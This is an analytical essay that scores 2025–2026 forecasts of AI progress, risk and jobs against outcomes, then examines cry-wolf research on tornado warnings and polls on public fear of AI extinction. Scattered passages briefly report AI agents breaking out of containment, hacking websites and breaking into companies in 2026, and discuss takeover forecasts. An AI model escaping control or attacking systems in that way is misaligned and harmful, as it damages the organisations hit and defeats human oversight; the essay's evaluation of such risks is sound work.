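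Later forecasts of AI progress were also too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a difficult programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts of AI progress, including his own, with 18 months of results. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. The largest error was about unsolved problems. The median respondent to a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem,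 one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million reward. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The people most worried about AI did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzed a survey of 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They forecast the best scores on five tests at the end of 2025:

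| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters did not generally exaggerate what AI would soon be able to do. They expected three leading companies to have annualized revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. But they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Most respondents came through a newsletter and posts about AI, so they may have followed the field more closely than the average advocate.

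According to Todd, it was mainly company leaders who expected too much, and only by a little. Advances they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. The most famous predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled forecasts as misses, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The website collects the most prominent predictions, so one success in five isn't a fair estimate of how often such forecasters are right.

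The two misses also differ in size. Anthropic told investors that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, so Amodei was about a year early for his own company, though not for programmers in general. Hinton's forecast required hospitals to stop needing radiologists, and they still hire them. He was predicting the future of a profession, which depends on much more than how well a model reads scans.

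### The moving date of "AI 2027"

The best-known detailed forecast by advocates is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes AI taking over the work of programmers and researchers at a fictional company and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told a reporter that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so" (The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025).

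In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster who gives 20% to 2027 and smaller chances to each of many later years can consider 2027 the most likely year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Still, few people who heard "by the end of 2027 or so" would have understood that the speaker thought a later date was more likely than not.

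In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a test of fixing software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%. AI was also speeding up research less than the group had thought, partly because they had overestimated the effect it was already having when they published the scenario.

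Forecasters who grade their own work have some room to be generous. The group could have reported 75% by averaging over individual predictions, but it chose a lower figure because it considered that average a worse measure, given that seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. It also judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, but admitted that one long passage about how companies train models had already been true when the scenario came out.

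At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's final stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the full automation of coding later, to 2029, and Lifland had moved his to the early 2030s. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median earlier, to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's estimates slightly again.

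The largest change came on 10 November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027.

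The authors deserve credit for publishing forecasts that could be proved wrong and for revising them in both directions. But an official who planned around their dates would have had to change plans several times in 20 months. The latest revision also relies heavily on one METR estimate, which ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. So far the scenario has predicted the direction of progress well and its speed fairly well, but this record doesn't test the ending in which AI kills nearly everyone.

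### The wall that skeptics saw in 2025

Skeptics had a good month in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and disappointed many people who had expected something close to AGI. In *GPT-5*, Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He wrote that systems like it had hit a wall, making real progress in some respects but none in others, and that even some people in the industry were realizing that "AGI in 2027" was marketing. He had already written in *GPT-5 hot take* that the idea of AGI in 2027 seemed more remote by the day.

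Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, was more cautious. He asked whether AI might not get much better for a while, and gave a technical reason to think so. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved mainly because companies made them larger and trained them on more text. As that method gave smaller returns, companies turned to refining models after the initial training, which he thought could produce better products but not continued large leaps. The Conversation's *GPT-5* (2025) was more tentative still, suggesting that the release might bring an end to ever more complicated models.

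These forecasts fared badly over the next 15 months. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

The Remote Labor Index is harder for skeptics to explain away, because Newport and Marcus had complained that better test scores were not making models more useful. The index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) and found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. About a year later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The model still fell short of a professional on most projects, but its success rate was more than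 16 times as high.

Newport was right that companies had changed their methods, but wrong that the new ones could not produce large leaps. Marcus can defend part of what he wrote, since he was criticizing "pure" scaling, the idea that making models bigger is enough by itself. Todd credits the progress to a combination of four things: larger initial training, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good results), more computation while a model answers, and software that lets it work as an agent. That explanation is compatible with Marcus's narrow claim, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI had hit a wall, because a reader told in 2025 that AI was stuck would not have expected the progress made in 2026.

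Marcus was also right about several claims of the opposite kind. His *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* quotes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any person by around the end of 2025, which Marcus offered to bet against. But he was wrong about mathematics. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress that followed, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". By late November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) was reporting a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

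Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge, a gifted mathematician, had guided the work over several months. He and Claude had also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which didn't generalize to much else. He had been less definite in October, when OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results without explaining its method. *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) allowed that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might have no use outside mathematics.

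His explanation fits the proof well, but it doesn't fit the freelance projects, because no program can check whether a client will like a design. If AI had improved only where a computer can verify the answer, scores on the Remote Labor Index should have risen much less.

Some skeptics have publicly revised their views. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that the models were close, though by then he was working with an AI forecasting company.

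In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complained that others keep changing what would convince them. He recalled that twenty years ago, he and even his most skeptical colleagues thought a sudden AI takeover was implausible because warning signs would come first. They said the time to panic would be when agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI solved Millennium problems. All of this has now happened. Aaronson is relying on memory, but he describes a standard that skeptics chose for themselves. The signs also came before any catastrophe, as the skeptics had said they would.

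### Two models that companies held back

Warnings of harm are harder to assess. A company that withholds a model as too dangerous to release gives an unusually specific warning, since it names the model and the harm.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It withheld the full version because its researchers feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and released larger versions in stages. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two young computer scientists, published their own copy of the full model, so the delay no longer kept it from the public. OpenAI released the full version in November, writing that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

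As a warning about GPT-2, this looks like a false alarm, although OpenAI had called it an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The researchers were also worried about where such models were heading, and that worry was roughly right. Within four years anyone could use ChatGPT to write fluent spam in bulk.

Anthropic's warning in April 2026 was about a much more capable system. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic limited it to selected organizations and asked them to use it to fix such flaws. Anthropic has restricted later Mythos models too.

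The claim about capability has held up. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The claim about harm is less certain. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. That increase is a real harm, though far from a collapse of the internet, and a count of flaws doesn't measure the damage from each one.

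Because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April, what happened afterward can't settle whether the warning was right. Nobody knows what would have happened if the company had sold it to everyone. Attackers might have done far more damage, or defenders with wider access might have fixed more flaws, as Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience suggests.

### The year-2000 bug

The best-known technology alarm of the 1990s was about the year 2000. To save memory, older software stored years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. A program that calculated interest or scheduled maintenance could then fail or give wrong answers. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and hospitals were at risk, and governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs.

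Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and the power stayed on. A ground system for American spy satellites failed for several days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Many people decided the Y2K threat had been a hoax, while the engineers replied that nothing had happened because they had done their jobs.

The Y2K bug caused little disruption at New Year 2000, as would be expected whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been imaginary. Testing a warning that people heeded requires looking at those who ignored it. The economist John Quiggin did this in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), and argued that countries and organizations that had done little fared about as well as those that had spent heavily. This is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but weaker evidence that the danger was imaginary, because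 places that did little often depended less on computers, and many used software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired.

The same method works for GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy was available from August 2019, and no wave of misuse followed, so OpenAI's caution can't explain why there wasn't one. No such comparison exists yet for Mythos.

A country could ignore the year-2000 bug and suffer alone, but a superintelligence that escaped from one country would threaten all of them, and extinction would leave no countries to compare. Engineers in the 1990s could also test for the bug before the date arrived by setting a computer's clock forward and seeing whether the program failed. AI developers can test for some dangerous behavior in advance, but they can't rehearse a takeover.

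An advocate could claim credit for every disaster that doesn't happen, and a skeptic could call every successful precaution a waste. A fair claim of credit should identify what the precaution stopped, because the absence of a disaster doesn't show that a warning prevented one. Programmers could show the lines of code they had corrected, and Anthropic's partners can show which flaws they have repaired.

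### Laboratory novices and young workers

A controlled experiment can test a warning by comparing people who have the technology with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested a fear that advocates often raise, that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons. In the study, 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, and the difference was not significant.

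This result counts against alarm about those models. Companies had already begun to treat some of them as dangerous. OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which the forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had given only a 30% chance of happening. A high rating could mean that a model gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. The trial suggests that models can do well on a company's tests without helping a novice much in the laboratory, where the novice also has to keep cells alive.

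Hardly anyone in the trial finished the core tasks, so a moderate benefit would have been difficult to detect. The models tested are also more than a year old, which is a long time given how badly forecasters have underestimated progress. The trial gives good reason to doubt claims made in 2025 that chatbots were already turning amateurs into bioweapon makers, but it is weak evidence that the models of late 2026 can't do so.

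Evidence about jobs is mixed. According to Newport, Amodei warned in mid-2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring in Canada, where youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

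The warning may be coming true for some young workers, but unemployment is nowhere near 20%. Todd thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI's abilities, but he notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this of a normal technology, but an abnormal one could also have had little effect so far, because businesses have had only months to use the best models.

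### Why neither record settles the question of extinction

Advocates have been more accurate than most skeptics about capability, but the tournament gives little support for trusting them more about everything else, since accuracy on its short-term questions was unrelated to people's views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule can be applied to test scores, but not to AI takeovers, because there are no past cases to form a trend.

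A forecast of extinction also depends on more than how capable AI becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skeptic sees a 10% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2035 and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. The overall risk is 1%. If the results of 2026 persuade the skeptic that superintelligence by 2035 is 50% likely, the risk rises to 5%. Faster progress can't push the risk above 10% unless the skeptic also raises the second number, which depends on whether people can control such a system.

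That is still a fivefold increase, and such gains in capability matter a great deal to people who dismissed the danger because they thought AI would stall. They matter much less to people who expect very capable systems to stay under control, for whom the break-outs of summer 2026 are more relevant than any mathematics result.

Skeptics sometimes make the opposite mistake and cite the failure of all earlier prophecies of doom as evidence that the risk is small. Anyone alive today would see only failed predictions of extinction whether the risk had been tiny or large, because a correct one would have left nobody to record it.

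Survival is some evidence, but how much depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a listener gives even odds to an advocate's forecast for a certain period and to the view that there is no risk at all. If humanity survives the period, the listener should lower the credence in the advocate's forecast from 50% to:

- 47% if the advocate had put the risk at 10%;
- 33% if the advocate had put it at 50%;
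- about 5% if the advocate had put it at 95%.

People who are nearly certain that disaster will come by a deadline can thus lose almost all their credibility if it doesn't, while someone like Hubinger would lose very little. But a missed deadline counts against them only if the system they feared exists. Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence, and nobody has, so the time since their book came out hasn't tested that claim.

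### Claims with dates still ahead

Several people have made claims that readers will be able to check within a decade. The most carefully designed is the bet that Marcus and Brundage made in December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then, and a panel of judges will decide. Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, but others include writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and making a Nobel-caliber discovery with little or no human help. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if he loses and Marcus will pay $2,000 if he does, so Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

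At the other extreme, Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, was speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto.

| Deadline | Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks | Brundage, against Marcus (Marcus and Brundage) |
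| End of 2027 | An AI researcher good enough to replace a company's whole research staff is likely | Lifland and colleagues |
| End of 2027 | 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2029 | High risk of an AI takeover | Christiano |
| About 2030 | AI could kill everyone | Coxon, describing what developers believe |
| 2030 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists: 1% (superforecasters), 9% (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute |
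| About mid-2030 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of up to 20% | Amodei, in Newport |
| 2036 | More than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans | Hubinger |

The forecasts of capability and jobs will be the easiest to score. Christiano's takeover forecast will be harder to score because he gave no probability. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, he could say that a high risk is not a certainty, and critics could say that he was wrong.

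Skeptics have fewer entries in the table because they seldom give dates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformation to take decades, which nobody can check soon, although they did make a specific prediction about forecasting contests. Marcus deserves credit for accepting a bet with a deadline. A skeptic who thinks AI will not automate research could likewise predict what share of a company's research it will be doing by the end of 2027.

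Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, but they are also campaigning for a slowdown. If they succeed and 2027 passes quietly, they will be in the same position as the programmers in January 2000, who had warned of the Y2K bug and worked to fix it before the predicted disaster failed to occur. Their critics will have no unprepared country to cite as evidence that the precautions were unnecessary.

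## What repeated alarm does to public trust and opinion

If 2027 passes quietly, skeptics expect people to take the next warning less seriously. Jones's title, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, alludes to the fable in which villagers tire of a shepherd boy's false alarms and ignore the true one. Researchers have tested whether people behave like the villagers, often by studying tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and can check which ones came true.

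### False tornado alarms

About three in four tornado warnings issued by the U.S. National Weather Service are false alarms. This share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can ask whether people respond less where it has been higher.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analyzed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. This is the strongest evidence that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings, but it is indirect, because casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

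Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behavior by interviewing people within a month of a warning. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. Yet their estimates of how often false alarms occurred were no higher than those of people elsewhere. If false alarms had reduced their trust, we would expect them to have noticed that false alarms were more common, so the counties may have differed in some other way.

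An experiment can rule out such differences. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people play a game in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost much more. A computer advised the players, and its advice was wrong more often for some than for others. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, there were 354 participants, and 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%) in one condition, compared with 38 of 56 (68%) in another. Players who received the nine extra false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made worse decisions. But making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly improve compliance.

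Even the better adviser in this game was wrong most of the time when it recommended salt, but its advice was still sound. If salting costs $1,000 and an untreated freeze costs $6,000, salting saves money on average whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six, so good advice to salt will often be followed by a night without a freeze. Similarly, someone who correctly warns of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, should expect about nine of them not to happen.

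The best evidence against the cry-wolf fable comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in twelve southeastern U.S. states in the summer of 2016 and matched their answers to five years of local warning records. In the average respondent's county, about 87% of tornado warnings had been false, but respondents put the figure at 39%. Their estimates did not correlate with the true ratio, and the true ratio did not predict whether they had taken shelter or other precautions after a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

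Lim and colleagues also asked how false alarms affected people's attitudes to later warnings. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess the warning. When a tornado didn't come, respondents reported much more relief and gratitude, and no significant increase in anger.

These results rely on what people remembered doing or expected to do, and people may flatter themselves about both. The estimates of the true ratio's effect are also imprecise. In one pair of surveys, the result implies that people in a county where every alarm was false could have had anywhere from half to more than three times the odds of acting, compared with people in a county with no false alarms. That range doesn't rule out a moderate cry-wolf effect.

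The studies suggest that false alarms can make people less responsive to warnings, but not that a few false alarms make people stop responding. Lim and colleagues cite work by Ripberger and others, who found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They now give fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, so trading one for the other would save no lives overall.

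### How far extinction resembles a tornado

A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and residents can then see whether it was right, but a warning that AI could kill everyone may go unresolved for decades. The delay could protect advocates, since the public would never see a clear false alarm, or hurt them if people count every year without a catastrophe as one. Trainor and colleagues found that most people call a warning false whenever the event doesn't happen as predicted, while forecasters use a narrower definition. Much of the public might therefore decide that Hubinger was wrong if humanity is alive in 2036, even though he said survival was more likely.

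Tornado warnings also come true often enough to remind people why they exist, which an extinction warning can't do. Roughly 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every warning in the five-year record had been false, the nearest comparison in the tornado research. They did not stand out as less likely to act, but they had surely seen pictures of tornado damage elsewhere. For AI, smaller incidents such as the break-outs of summer 2026 may provide that kind of reminder.

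Most people can heed a tornado warning by spending half an hour in a safe room, but heeding the strongest AI warnings would mean halting an industry for years, so people may forgive fewer mistakes. Tornado warnings also come from a single agency, while many people with very different views warn about AI. An advocate who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may lose credibility because someone else predicted one with certainty by a date that has passed. Weather research doesn't show how far distrust spreads from one speaker to another.

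One finding from the weather experiments probably does carry over to warnings about AI. LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from another game, in which players responded better to stated probabilities than to flat recommendations, whose false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. A mild night contradicts "it will freeze" but not "there is a 30% chance of freezing". These results count against the argument for exaggeration, although forecasters can check the odds of frost against long records and nobody can do that for extinction.

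### Fear with something to do

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) tested whether warnings can frighten people so much that they stop listening. It combined 127 papers on frightening messages, covering more than 27,000 people, and found no conditions under which fear backfired. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen person who saw a frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when they asked for a single action rather than a lasting change of habit.

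Much of this research is about health, where people who hear a warning can protect themselves by getting a vaccination or a screening test. AI-risk advocates can also ask for a single action, such as signing a petition or calling a representative, but one signature does little to make the signer safer. The studies mostly measured a message's effect soon after people saw it, so they show that fear can persuade, but not whether it still does after years of repetition.

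### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

Some people who share the advocates' fears think extinction is the wrong thing to talk about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. They blame three habits of mind:

- People avoid reminders of their own death.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid self-improvement seem unrealistic to them.
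- They pay more attention to what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages usually help, which makes the first mechanism doubtful as a general rule.

Their evidence about public interest is better. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. News of his death apparently raised interest in regulation more than the pause letter and Britain's AI Safety Summit had.

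Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale would let them call every message important.

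Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Among people aged 18 to 24 it came fourth.

The test is a useful guide to which message to try first, but it ranks messages only against one another. It doesn't show how many people any message would move, so even the lowest-ranked could still move many. Participants also said what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. The test included only three messages about extinction, which is a small sample. One unpopular line about AI as a therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, and a badly written line about extinction could have done the same to that theme.

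The timing of a warning also matters. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, to its audience already knowing about Hiroshima. By the same reasoning, a warning about losing control of AI may be more persuasive now that AI agents have broken into real companies, which happened nine months after the researchers ran their test.

They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using the resulting pressure to push for audits, safety tests and liability rules, which would also help prevent catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign could stall at something like parental controls for chatbots, but they don't discuss the risk to trust. If an organization that mainly fears extinction talks only about children because that message tests better, parents who find out may feel used. The organization could avoid this by saying openly that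 it worries about both.

A poll from the following year supports their view that fear of extinction doesn't by itself make people treat AI as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on 3,008 registered voters surveyed between 29 May and 3 June. While 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, hardly more than the share among all voters. Either the rest had decided that nothing could be done, or many of them didn't mean "likely" very seriously.

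### One fear, many percentages

Several polls followed Coxon's thread of 8 September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That figure combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. A person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely, and the words "could potentially" make the statement easy to agree with.

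Politico asked about the size of the risk instead. Its poll of 2,064 adults, which Public First ran on 13–15 September, found that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. Another 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) counted all three groups as fearing that outcome, but someone who calls the risk moderate hasn't necessarily said they are afraid.

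The table shows how much the headline figure depends on the question and on which answers a journalist adds up.

| Reported by | Date of interviews | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | AI is "almost certain" to destroy humanity | 17% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | The risk is at least "significant" | 37% |
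| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Very concerned about a threat to human survival | 38% |
| The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026 | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

An advocate could quote the last row and a skeptic the first, and both would be accurate.

Conditions in a survey question have a similar effect. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who fully expects proper safeguards could agree without being worried.

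Answers about what to do also depend on the options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would apparently accept a slowdown.

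General attitudes to AI are just as hard to measure. An NBC News poll reported in March found that 26% of 1,000 registered voters viewed AI favorably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). In July, a HarrisX survey of 2,011 registered voters found 56% favorable and 36% unfavorable (Barrab, 2026). Opinion probably didn't change that much in four months, especially since other polls found it becoming more negative. The gap more likely comes from differences in the questions and in how the pollsters reached people.

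### Before and after Coxon's thread

None of the September polls can show how much Coxon's thread changed public opinion. Respondents had also heard about the attack on Hugging Face, and by the middle of the month Amodei, Altman and Musk had all called for slower development. Jain's poll was taken before the thread, but the gap between its 27% and Politico's 37% could come entirely from differences in question wording. To isolate the thread's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question just before and just after it, and to compare people who saw it with similar people who didn't. Hoes and Gilardi could isolate the effect of their headlines because they chose at random who read them.

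Quinnipiac repeated one question, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% of Americans thought it would, little changed from March. The figure had been 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025), so most of the rise came before the break-outs and Coxon's resignation. This is some evidence against a large shift in September, but answers about daily life may not reflect a new fear of extinction.

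A longer series of polls gives weak evidence that people tire of warnings about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the statement on extinction. The share fell to 31% in 2025, perhaps because people had tired of the warnings, or because they had become used to chatbots and found them useful. It rose to 39% in 2026, so any fatigue was temporary.

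In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. People who had stopped listening to warnings would probably not answer this way. However, the poll doesn't show whether respondents' concern came from the advocates, the incidents or worries about their jobs.

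### Liberals and conservatives

The public's reaction may depend increasingly on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

These figures don't fit the idea that repeated alarm simply wears people out. Liberals became more concerned, and conservatives ended up about where they had started. Both groups heard three more years of warnings, so something else may explain the difference. Conservatives may have taken their cue from Trump, who has dismissed warnings of existential risk. Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI as its developers grew closer to his administration. YouGov's figures don't show whether either explanation is right.

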